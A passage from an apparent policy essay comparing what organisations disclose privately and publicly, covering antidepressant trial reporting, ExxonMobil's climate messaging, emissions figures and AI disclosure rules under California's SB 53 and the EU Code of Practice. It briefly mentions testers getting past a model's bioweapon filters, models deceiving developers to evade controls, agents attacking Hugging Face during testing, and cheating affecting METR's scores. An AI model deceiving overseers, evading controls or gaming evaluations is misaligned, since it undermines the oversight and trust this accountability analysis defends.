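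Financial claims also have a date by which the truth becomes public. AT&T published its revenue less than seven weeks after the finance chief's webcast, so anyone could compare it with the forecasts. Rating agencies build a track record as some companies they grade default and others do not. An evaluator who judges the risk of catastrophe to be low cannot easily build one. If ten models in a row each carried a 1% risk, there would still be a 90% chance of no catastrophe. At 0.01% each, the chance would be 99.9%. Ten releases without a catastrophe therefore barely help to distinguish the two risks, although the first is a hundred times greater.

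The small number of AI evaluation reports is another problem. Ederington and colleagues had 1,643 rating changes, enough to average out the peculiarities of individual companies. METR's list had only fifteen reports, several of them about the same company, and no rule change divided them into a "before" and an "after".

The standard remedy for selective disclosure in finance is to tell everyone at once. Early knowledge of a company's sales is valuable only while other people lack it, so publishing the figure removes the advantage without hurting anybody. But a working method for getting past a model's safeguards against biological misuse would be more dangerous if everyone had it. A regulator can't fix selective disclosure of that kind of information by ordering publication, so the public has to depend on what the people who have seen it are willing and allowed to say.

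## Drug trials in regulators' files and in journals

Financial researchers mostly have to infer what a company said in private, but researchers who study medicines can sometimes read it. A drug company seeking to sell a new medicine in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of every trial it registered in support of the application, including those that failed. Doctors learn about the same trials mainly from medical journals. An outsider who obtains both accounts can compare them trial by trial.

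Turner (2004), who had reviewed psychiatric drugs for the FDA, explained in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* why the agency's files are so useful for this comparison. Before a trial starts, the company sends the FDA a protocol that sets out the methods and names the primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the trial succeeded. When the company later applies for approval, FDA reviewers often reanalyse the raw data by those methods. The company therefore can't hide the trial from the agency or switch to a more flattering measurement once it knows the results.

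Switching matters because a trial produces many measurements. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of ten independent measurements, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

Turner gave the example of a slow-release form of the antidepressant paroxetine, tested against panic disorder. A published review article stated that three well-designed studies had shown that the drug worked. The FDA's statistician found only one of the three strongly positive. In the second, the planned analysis gave a *p*-value of 0.38, so a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large 38% of the time. A secondary analysis gave 0.039, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study failed on both analyses.

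### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews with journal articles for twelve antidepressants that the agency had approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews of the four newest drugs were on the FDA's website. For the other eight, the researchers used paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The reviews covered 74 short-term, placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients.

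The researchers then looked for a journal article on each trial, matching them by drug, doses, number of patients, any comparison drug, length and lead investigator. If they found nothing in databases and reference lists, they contacted the manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline for replying. They counted a trial as unpublished only if none of these steps turned up an article. Few articles named a primary outcome, so the researchers used whichever comparison between drug and placebo the article reported first.

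| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

"Questionable" trials had missed their primary outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones, or had failed for other reasons. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) looked positive, whereas 38 of 74 (51%) were positive in the FDA's files.

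The public record differed from the FDA's for 34 trials, including those that were never published, and the difference favoured the drug in 33 of them. The FDA judged about as many trials positive as not, so many differences could have gone the other way. If both directions had been equally likely, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about 2 in a billion. The true chance is higher because companies make publication decisions about several trials at once, but chance still doesn't plausibly explain the gap.

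The eleven recast trials are the most troubling because a reader of those articles had no reason to suspect anything was missing. Nine articles omitted the disappointing primary result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better secondary result.

### How much better the drugs looked

Turner and colleagues measured each drug's benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the spread of results among patients. The FDA's data gave an average effect size of 0.31, and the journal articles gave 0.41, which is 32% higher. The effect size in the journals was higher for all twelve drugs, by 11% to 69%.

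If patients' results follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.31 means that a random patient on the drug does better than a random patient on placebo about 59% of the time. At 0.41, the figure is about 61%. Every drug still beat placebo when the researchers combined all its trials, so the missing data exaggerated how well the drugs worked but did not make ineffective drugs look effective.

For the published trials alone, the FDA's data gave an effect size of 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the increase came from leaving trials out and 0.04 from the way articles reported the rest. Both causes also appear in the results for individual drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, 60% of the trials of sertraline (Zoloft) were unpublished, and its effect size was 64% higher in the journals. Fluoxetine (Prozac) had no unpublished trials, but its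 effect size was 14% higher.

The study has some weaknesses. Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials together, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in those articles. Judging whether an article "conveyed" a positive result was partly subjective. They also acknowledged that the methods a company agrees on with the FDA are not always the best ones, though fixing them in advance limits false positives. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain such a strong pattern, since even without the questionable trials, only 3 of the 24 clearly negative ones were published as negative.

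Articles can also report a failed primary outcome correctly but play it down. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, de Vries and colleagues (2018) added 31 trials of newer drugs to the original 74. The FDA had judged 52 of the 105 trials negative or questionable. Of these, 27 were never published, ten were published as positive, and five more had abstracts that concluded the treatment worked, which leaves at most ten that were plainly presented as unsuccessful.

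Turner's later work found the same bias to a lesser degree in trials of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety, so antidepressants may be an unusually bad case. But a 2010 review, *Reporting bias in medical research*, found examples of bias in 40 conditions and around 50 treatments.

### Registers and reporting laws

In 2000 the US government launched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, but many companies ignored it at first. In one early check that Turner cited, only 48% of 127 eligible company-sponsored cancer trials were on the register. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of paroxetine, accusing it of hiding data on antidepressants in children. Later that year, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The rate of registration rose by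 73% over five months in 2005. In 2007 Congress required registration for many trials and a public database of basic results.

A public register shows that a trial exists and what it was meant to measure, so outsiders can notice if its results never appear or its main outcome changes. A results database makes the results public even if no journal publishes them. Turner also wanted the FDA to release all its reviews of approved drugs, because in 2004 it was posting them only sporadically.

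### Four newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Those drugs had 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, journals reported seven (47%) as negative and two as positive, and six were not published. For the older drugs, the researchers put the share of negative trials reported as negative at 11% (4 of 37). The 2008 paper has 3 of 36, but the difference is too small to matter.

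For the newer drugs, the effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. That gap of 0.05 was half the 0.10 gap for the older drugs, but the newer drugs also had smaller effects, so the proportional exaggeration fell less, from 32% to about 21%.

Vilazodone, which the FDA approved in January 2011, accounts for most of the remaining problem. Its maker ran seven trials, but only the two positive ones appeared in journals. Doctors therefore saw two successes in two trials, while the FDA also saw the five negative results. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of wrongly beating placebo in any one trial. Its chance of succeeding in both of two trials is about 1 in 1,600, but its chance of succeeding in at least two of seven is about 1 in 80. The full record still favours vilazodone, but much less strongly than the published trials alone.

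A partial defence of the missing trials is that both successful trials used 40 mg a day, while three of the five failures tested only 20 mg or less. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the gap between the FDA's data and the journals nearly disappeared. Even so, a doctor would want to know that lower doses had failed.

The two negative trials that were published as a success tested desvenlafaxine. A single article combined them and handled patients who dropped out by a different method from the planned one, and the combined result was statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using results from the planned method, the combined result was not significant (*p* = 0.27).

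All eight hidden or recast trials involved these two drugs, and the two newest drugs had none. That is encouraging, but with so few drugs, the improvement may reflect the habits of a few companies. The researchers thought that the new rules had probably played a major role, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the change anyway.

Their list of the 30 trials gives a public registry number for 22, and all 22 reached a journal in some form. Only two of the eight trials without a number did. Registration may have made it harder for companies to leave a trial unpublished, or the unregistered trials may date from a time when companies felt freer to do so. Registration did not prevent recasting, since both of the pooled desvenlafaxine trials had numbers.

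### Rules that many sponsors ignore

Sponsors generally must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year after a trial ends. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under this rule had posted no results. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers to remind them of the requirement.

The FDA rarely goes beyond preliminary warnings. It has sent 232 of them since 2013 but only eight formal notices, and it has fined nobody (McDermott, *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*). In October it sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). According to Turner and colleagues, uncollected fines had passed $5 billion by 2022.

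European sponsors do worse. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study of the first 234 trials due to report under a law that took effect in 2022. Sponsors reported 116 on time and 20 late, and published no substantive results for the other 98. The study also found 47 supposed results documents that left out a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. Apparently nobody had checked them. In its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), the European Medicines Agency promised better monitoring, more reminders and a regular count of trials with results.

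Compliance is much better for studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug. RAPS's *Study* (2026) reports that companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the vast majority of the results. One likely reason is that the FDA is waiting for each specific study.

### Who left the results out

Drug companies may not be solely responsible for unpublished negative results. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2008 that they could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit these results or journals had rejected them. One of Turner's coauthors, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, had named the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Sparks (2009) explains in *Prying Open the File Drawer* that the term describes researchers' tendency to publish positive results much more readily than negative ones. Researchers with no commercial interest may also leave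 uninteresting results unpublished.

Later evidence makes it easier to assign responsibility. Researchers can post dull results on a register, so journal editors can't be to blame for the results missing from it. Profit isn't the whole explanation either. Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting* describes an Oxford study of 7,274 trials on an earlier European register, in which companies reported more reliably than universities, hospitals and charities. Neglect is probably a large part of the problem, but it explains the eleven recast trials less convincingly, because somebody had to write those articles and choose which result came first.

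Press releases allow a cleaner test, because companies write them without a journal's involvement. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" with its reasons. Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 such letters, sent between 2008 and 2013, with the companies' announcements. According to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015), 11 letters had no matching press release, and another 13 had releases that contained none of the FDA's points. In those 24 cases, investors and patients learned none of the FDA's reasons from the company. RAPS reports that the releases included 93 of the 687 points in the letters, or 14%, but that figure alone proves little because a short announcement can't include every detail of a long letter.

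In July 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters, starting with more than 200. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* thought companies had since become more forthcoming, because a published letter would make a misleading announcement easy to expose. This is the change one would expect, but the analysts were giving an impression, not a count.

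The policy has been fragile. BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026) reports that an unnamed drugmaker complained through its lawyers that the letters revealed confidential information, including a "roadmap to competitors" in one case. Releases stopped in April 2026 and resumed in July, when the agency published 14 more letters (Fierce Biotech, 2026). They appeared to have stopped again by November, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

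### What AI evaluation lacks

Turner and colleagues could measure the gap because the FDA had a complete list of trials, fixed before anyone knew the results, and a full private file on each trial. Outsiders could also eventually read the FDA's reviews. The researchers needed the list to count the 23 missing trials and the protocols to identify the eleven trials recast as successes.

AI safety tests have no register like the one for drug trials. A company can run a test many times, with different prompts and versions of a model, and nobody outside knows how many results it left out. Even when a company says it fixed its thresholds in advance, as OpenAI did for biology, outsiders may not be able to check them. A register would also be harder to design for AI. A drug trial takes months and involves hundreds of patients, so it is obvious what counts as one, whereas an engineer might run a rough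 version of a safety test several times in a morning.

Outside evaluators of AI companies have only a partial equivalent of a drug regulator's private files. METR has seen unredacted risk reports, internal test scores and raw transcripts, but mostly on terms each company negotiated, and it can't assume that it has seen every relevant test.

The public has almost no way to see withheld AI safety information later. After the FDA approves a drug, it publishes many of its reviews with trade secrets removed. No rule requires AI companies to release the full version of a risk report once a model is obsolete, when the withheld details have presumably lost much of their commercial value. OpenAI's published contract terms end some confidentiality after two years, which might let an evaluator reveal a little.

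Even in medicine, the comparison came late. Half of the twelve antidepressants had been on the market for more than eleven years when the 2008 study appeared, and doctors had been prescribing them on the basis of the journal articles all that time. AI companies replace their models within months, so a comparison that took as long would come too late to affect decisions about the models it covered.

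## Climate and emissions: statements to different audiences

Turner's comparison of drug trials with journal articles depended on the FDA's files. No regulator keeps similar files on oil companies' private views of climate science, but in 2015 journalists published internal papers from Exxon, which had merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of picking out misleading statements. It posted many of the papers itself, along with a list of its scientists' publications, and told people to read everything and make up their own minds.

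### 187 documents, sorted by audience

Supran and Oreskes (2017) took up that challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They collected 187 of the companies' documents and sorted them by how easily the public could read them. The public documents included 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements written like opinion articles, which ran in The New York Times between 1989 and 2004.

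The two researchers read each document's abstract, introduction and conclusion and at least skimmed the rest. They marked passages that accepted or doubted that global warming was real and human-caused, then gave the whole document one of several codes, such as "acknowledge", "doubt" or a mixture of the two. One researcher coded every document. As a check, both independently coded 36 randomly chosen documents, and their overall codes matched 89% of the time.

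Doubting global warming was reasonable in 1980, so they excused doubts that the planet was warming up to 1990, and doubts that humans were the cause up to 1995. Those are the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, first reached each conclusion.

| Type of document | Number | Number taking a position | Of those, acknowledged human-caused warming | Of those, expressed only doubt, beyond what was reasonable at the time |
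|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% | At most 5% |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and conference papers | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

The 80% figure for internal papers depends heavily on excusing early doubts, because all but two of those papers predate the IPCC's 1990 report. Without that allowance, only 3 of 18 internal papers acknowledged human-caused warming without also expressing doubt, while 11 mixed acknowledgement with doubt and 4 expressed only doubt. Counting every document with at least some acknowledgement depends less on the allowance and still shows a large gap, with 14 of 18 internal papers (78%) compared with 5 of 26 advertorials (19%).

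The internal papers cautiously presented both doubts about warming and an estimate of it, while the public mostly heard only the doubts. In a 1982 briefing, Exxon staff wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, but they estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause about 1.3 to 3.1 °C of warming. In a 1997 advertorial, Mobil told newspaper readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

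The 36 advertorials also never mentioned the financial risk that limits on emissions would leave some fossil fuels unusable. The companies' staff discussed this risk in 24 of the other documents. If advertorials had raised it as often as the other documents did, about six would have mentioned it, though an advertisement has less room than a report.

In an internal strategy memo from 1988, Exxon planned to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect. The memo is direct evidence of motive, which researchers usually have to guess when they find a gap between two accounts.

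Most of the science was never secret, however. Supran and Oreskes agree that ExxonMobil did not suppress its research and that it contributed to climate science. But they estimate that a typical scientific publication on the company's list had tens to hundreds of readers, while the advertorials could reach millions. The gap was therefore mainly between what specialists and the public were told. AI companies can create a similar gap by putting an important qualification in a long system card and leaving it out of the launch announcement, as Anthropic did with METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

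### Checking the company's forecasts

Temperature projections can be checked against measured temperatures, whereas coding text always involves judgment. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) evaluated every available projection that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists had modelled or reported between 1977 and 2003. Most of the projections matched the warming that followed, and they were at least as good as those by independent academics and governments. In a conference summary of the study, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) concluded that the company knew by the 1980s how much warming its products were likely to cause.

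"Knew" is a little strong, because a forecast that turns out to be right may have been quite uncertain at the time. Still, the company's scientists had estimates as good as anyone's, and its executives kept telling the public that such estimates were worth little. In 2013, when decades of measurements were available to compare with the early forecasts, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said of climate models that "they are not competent".

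The 2023 study also avoids two weaknesses of the earlier one. It doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a sentence, and it excludes Mobil, whose advertising caused much of the dispute over the earlier study.

### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil called the 2017 study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said that activists had paid for it and written it. The company also said that the researchers had admitted that their earlier claims about hidden research were wrong. Oreskes and Supran (2017) replied in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* that they had never made such claims. Harvard and a Rockefeller philanthropy funded the study. InsideClimate News, the site that obtained many of the internal papers, reported in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* that it also receives Rockefeller money. The Rockefeller funding is a good reason to check the work carefully, but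 it doesn't change what was in the advertorials.

In 2020, Vijay Swarup, the company's vice president for research and development, published its more serious objections in the same journal as the study. He objected to the choice of documents, the mixing of two companies, and the coding.

Swarup objected that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and that Greenpeace, which campaigns against ExxonMobil, had picked them. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), Supran and Oreskes answered that at most 4% of the companies' advertorials took any position on global warming, so they needed only a small share. They also searched a newspaper archive for advertorials that Greenpeace had missed. In an addendum based on 1,448 advertisements, they found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether warming was real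 and human-caused, of which 28 (72%) expressed doubt.

They said their original finding was reinforced, and the main conclusion held up, but the share of advertorials expressing doubt fell from 81% to 72%. If they left their original codes unchanged, only about 7 of the 13 new advertorials expressed doubt, compared with 21 of the original 26. Greenpeace's collection probably made the companies look somewhat worse than a complete one would have. The companies' advertising also changed. From 2005 to 2009, most advertorials that took a position acknowledged warming, though nearly always indirectly, by discussing ways to cut emissions.

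The objection about mixing companies was stronger. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, 25 of the 36 original advertorials appeared before Exxon and Mobil merged. Those 25 were Mobil's, while the internal papers and research came mostly from Exxon. Much of the original comparison was therefore between Exxon's science and Mobil's advertising. Supran and Oreskes correctly pointed out that their references attributed each advertorial to the right company, but their headline percentages still combined the two companies.

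The addendum largely fixes this problem. Among ExxonMobil's own advertorials from 2000 to 2004, 12 of the 16 that took a position expressed doubt about human-caused warming, while the company's scientists were publishing papers that took it for granted. In 2004, for example, one of its scientists wrote about how carbon dioxide from human activity affects the climate, and the company told newspaper readers that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine "the human role in recent climate change".

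The evidence on Mobil shows more about what it had been told than about what it believed. In a 1983 status report, Mobil staff noted estimates that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 3 to 6 °F (about 1.7 to 3.3 °C), but stressed the uncertainty. Mobil later helped fund climate research at Columbia University. It therefore had good access to the science when it ran its advertorials, but there is no large set of internal Mobil papers to count.

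The private record is also thin for the years that matter most, with only four internal papers that took a position dating from 1989 to 2004. A 2002 document that Supran and Oreskes classed as internal described the IPCC as biased towards playing down uncertainty. Some managers may have believed what the advertorials said. Nobody outside the company has a complete list of its internal papers, so the missing ones could support or contradict this.

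Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this kind of analysis at Cleveland State University, criticized the coding. ExxonMobil hired her to review the study and submitted her review in court. According to InsideSources, she objected that the documents were neither a complete set nor a random sample. She also objected that the researchers had done the coding themselves, because coders should ideally not know what a study is trying to show. Supran and Oreskes responded that her review had never passed peer review and that Swarup had failed to mention that ExxonMobil paid for it. Neuendorf had disclosed the payment herself, as the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change* reported.

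Her point about the coders is fair, even though she was paid, because two researchers with the same expectations can agree 89% of the time and share the same bias. Blind coding would have been better, though an advertorial is easy to recognise even without its label. But the researchers published the passages behind their codes, and they say ExxonMobil has not disputed any of the codes. At least nine of the 28 doubting advertorials in the larger set would have to be wrongly coded for doubt not to be the majority position.

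In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) used software to compare the language of 180 of the documents. They found that the company publicly overemphasised some terms and topics and avoided others. This method relies less on coders' judgment, but it can't correct for any bias in which documents survived or became public.

Neuendorf was also right that counting statements can't show what readers came to believe. The evidence supports the conclusion that the advertorials were misleading, but doesn't measure how many people they misled. The main finding still holds that ExxonMobil's statements to the general public expressed much more doubt about climate change than its scientists' work did, and that the difference favoured the company's business, although the gap was somewhat smaller than the 2017 figures suggested.

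### Two figures for the same emissions

A newspaper advertisement and a scientific paper can reasonably differ in emphasis, but a company should give two audiences the same number for its greenhouse gas emissions in a given year if they ask for the same measure.

*Voluntary Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Depoers, Jeanjean and Jerome, 2016) compared the emissions that French listed companies voluntarily disclosed in their own corporate reports with those the same companies disclosed to the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP). The CDP is a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies, largely on behalf of investors. The emissions in the corporate reports were lower by a statistically significant amount, though not necessarily a large one.

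CDP answers are often public, so this compares what companies tell specialists with what they tell a broader audience, more than it compares secret figures with public ones. The broader audience got the more flattering account, as with ExxonMobil.

Depoers and colleagues thought the result fitted stakeholder theory, the idea that companies adapt what they disclose to the groups whose support they need. They also found that when the two figures differed, companies explained their calculation methods more fully in their corporate reports, and suggested that the companies wanted both figures to look credible. This counts somewhat against deliberate deception, because a company trying to hide a discrepancy would be unlikely to draw attention to its method. But a company could also use the extra explanation to defend a figure it had chosen because it was low.

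### How both figures can be right

A company's emissions total depends on which emissions it counts. Accountants divide emissions into "scope 1", which come directly from the company's own operations; "scope 2", which come from generating the energy it buys; and "scope 3", which are other indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers and from customers using its products.

Suppose a manufacturer's French factories emit 60,000 tonnes a year, its foreign factories emit 30,000, and generating the electricity it buys emits another 10,000. If its corporate report covers only direct emissions in France and its CDP answer covers all three sources, the report will show 60,000 tonnes and the CDP answer 100,000. The first figure is 40% lower. Neither is false, but a reader who doesn't know which emissions each one covers will be misled.

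The choice of which emissions to count can matter far more than this. Réseau Action Climat (2016), a French network of climate groups, said that buildings and employee commuting accounted for only 0.4% of the bank Crédit Agricole's emissions. If so, a total that included the bank's indirect emissions would be about 250 times as large as one that covered only buildings and commuting. The group said that companies generally chose which emissions to count, and that French rules on emissions assessments recommended including indirect emissions but didn't require it.

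Rules like that could produce a systematic gap without any intent to deceive. If many companies counted only what the law required in their own reports but answered a broader questionnaire for the CDP, the corporate figures would usually be lower. If companies picked boundaries at random, the corporate figure should be higher about as often as lower. The pattern that Depoers and colleagues found therefore suggests a common cause, but it isn't enough to tell whether that cause was the rules or a preference for flattering numbers. To find out, someone would have to recalculate both figures for the same sites, gases, period and scopes. Any gap that remained would need an explanation other than differing definitions.

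Other research makes it plausible that incomplete boundaries were common. *Does stakeholder pressure influence corporate GHG emissions reporting?* examined European companies from 2005 to 2009 and found that, on average, only 15% of those that disclosed emissions did so completely. Outside pressure made companies more likely to disclose something but did not make their disclosures more complete. External assurance may not solve the problem either. *GHG Reporting and Impression Management* (2018), a study of five years of reports from 21 energy companies, concluded that it was ineffective at ensuring good data.

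In France, by contrast, Fromont, Vo and Lux found that the quality of large listed companies' mandatory emissions reporting improved between 2016 and 2019, even without enforcement. These studies measured the quality of reporting, not differences between what companies said in two channels, so they qualify the French comparison but don't replicate it.

AI safety figures, like emissions figures, depend on what is counted. For example, METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied greatly depending on how METR counted cheating. A company could give an evaluator one such figure and the public another without saying anything false. An outsider who noticed the difference would need to know how the company calculated each figure before calling it a contradiction.

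## Laws that require one report for officials and another for the public

French companies could publish one emissions figure and send investors another partly because they were free to choose what each figure covered. Lawmakers have begun to restrict such freedom for companies developing advanced AI. California's rules took effect in January 2026, the European Union gained the power to enforce its own in August, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

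To see how these laws differ, suppose a company tests the filters meant to stop its new model from helping with biological weapons, and testers get past them in 12 of 100 attempts. The company patches the weakness and launches the model a week later without repeating the full test. Its staff record the 12 failures and the lack of a full retest in an internal file. In the system card, the company writes that the filters "performed well".

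### California's public reports and private summaries

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each of these large developers must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

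Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. State officials don't receive a fuller version of the transparency report. The summaries could be valuable, since the attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but a late amendment removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

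A company may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Anthropic already did most of this voluntarily in its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, but METR found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. SB 53 has no general exception for commercially sensitive material, so a company that removed such a passage from a required document would have to show that it was a trade secret or that another listed ground applied.

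In the example, the company could lawfully conceal how the testers got past the filters, because publishing the method would endanger people. Concealing the failure rate would be much harder to justify on that ground. But the law requires only a summary of the results, and a company can write one so vague that it contains nothing to redact. The redaction rule would then not require the company to explain any removal or keep an unredacted version.

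The state wouldn't receive an incident report about the failed test either. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

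### When a false statement breaks the law

The company's bigger legal problem would be the phrase "performed well". SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The company could say that it had fixed the weakness and honestly believed the filters now worked. But if it hadn't fully retested them, a court might well find that belief unreasonable.

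The exemption would probably cover many of the disclosure gaps found so far. Anthropic's summary of its staff survey on Opus 4.6, for example, was inaccurate, but Anthropic had a plausible reason for the miscount. A company that repeated such a claim after an evaluator had corrected it would have a much weaker defence.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The committee's analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption in the same set of amendments. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is less than half an hour's sales. If the company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty for one misleading sentence would be $100,000, which is probably much less than the cost of delaying a launch to repeat a test. Damage to its reputation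 might deter it more than the penalty.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check redactions or compare a company's public statements with its private records. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers. The attorney general could obtain the internal file and compare it with the system card, but would first need some reason to suspect a mismatch.

As of early December 2026, no company is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may matter more than any penalty, because litigation can give the state access to internal records. That access could lead to the first official comparison of what an AI company says about safety in private and in public.

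### Whom an employee may tell

California depends heavily on employees to report a mismatch, because nobody is required to look for one. SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules, and from using a contract to prevent such reports. A covered employee who had seen the internal file could tell the attorney general if the statement in the system card was unlawfully misleading, even under a confidentiality agreement that forbade it.

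An employee who sues must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard would help an employee whose employer says it dismissed them for mishandling information. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

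The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

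SB 53 protects covered employees who report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct it, but not those who report it to an external evaluator. An employee who told METR about a misleading system card would not get this protection, although METR might understand the problem better than a state lawyer would. SB 53 doesn't protect METR's own staff either, because they don't work for the developer, even though they may be the only outsiders who have read both accounts.

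### Europe's full report and conditional summary

The EU gives officials much more information. Its AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most capable models, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns them into detailed commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

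A company that follows the Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version without delay.

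The report must contain a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and a description of the safeguards and their limitations. It must also include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In the example, the company would have to report the 12 failures. If it tried to hide them but still chose five samples at random from the 100 attempts, there would be a 48% chance that at least one showed the filters failing. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 20 would raise the chance to about 94%.

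Companies have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and don't need to for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The summary must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make safeguards less effective. Unlike California's law, the Code doesn't require them to mark the removals or give reasons.

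The company in the example could therefore give the AI Office the figure of 12 and publish a summary saying only that it tested and improved the filters. That disclosure gap would quite possibly be lawful. The phrase "performed well" would be harder to defend because it misdescribes the result.

The AI Office would have both the full report and the public summary and could easily notice the difference. The Code doesn't oblige it to compare them or to tell the public if they conflict. The Code also contains no separate ban on misleading the public, so the Commission would have to argue that a misleading summary breached the company's duties under the Act. The Commission has clearer grounds to fine a company that gives it false information. California, by contrast, punishes a company for misleading the public but doesn't collect the full report that might prove it.

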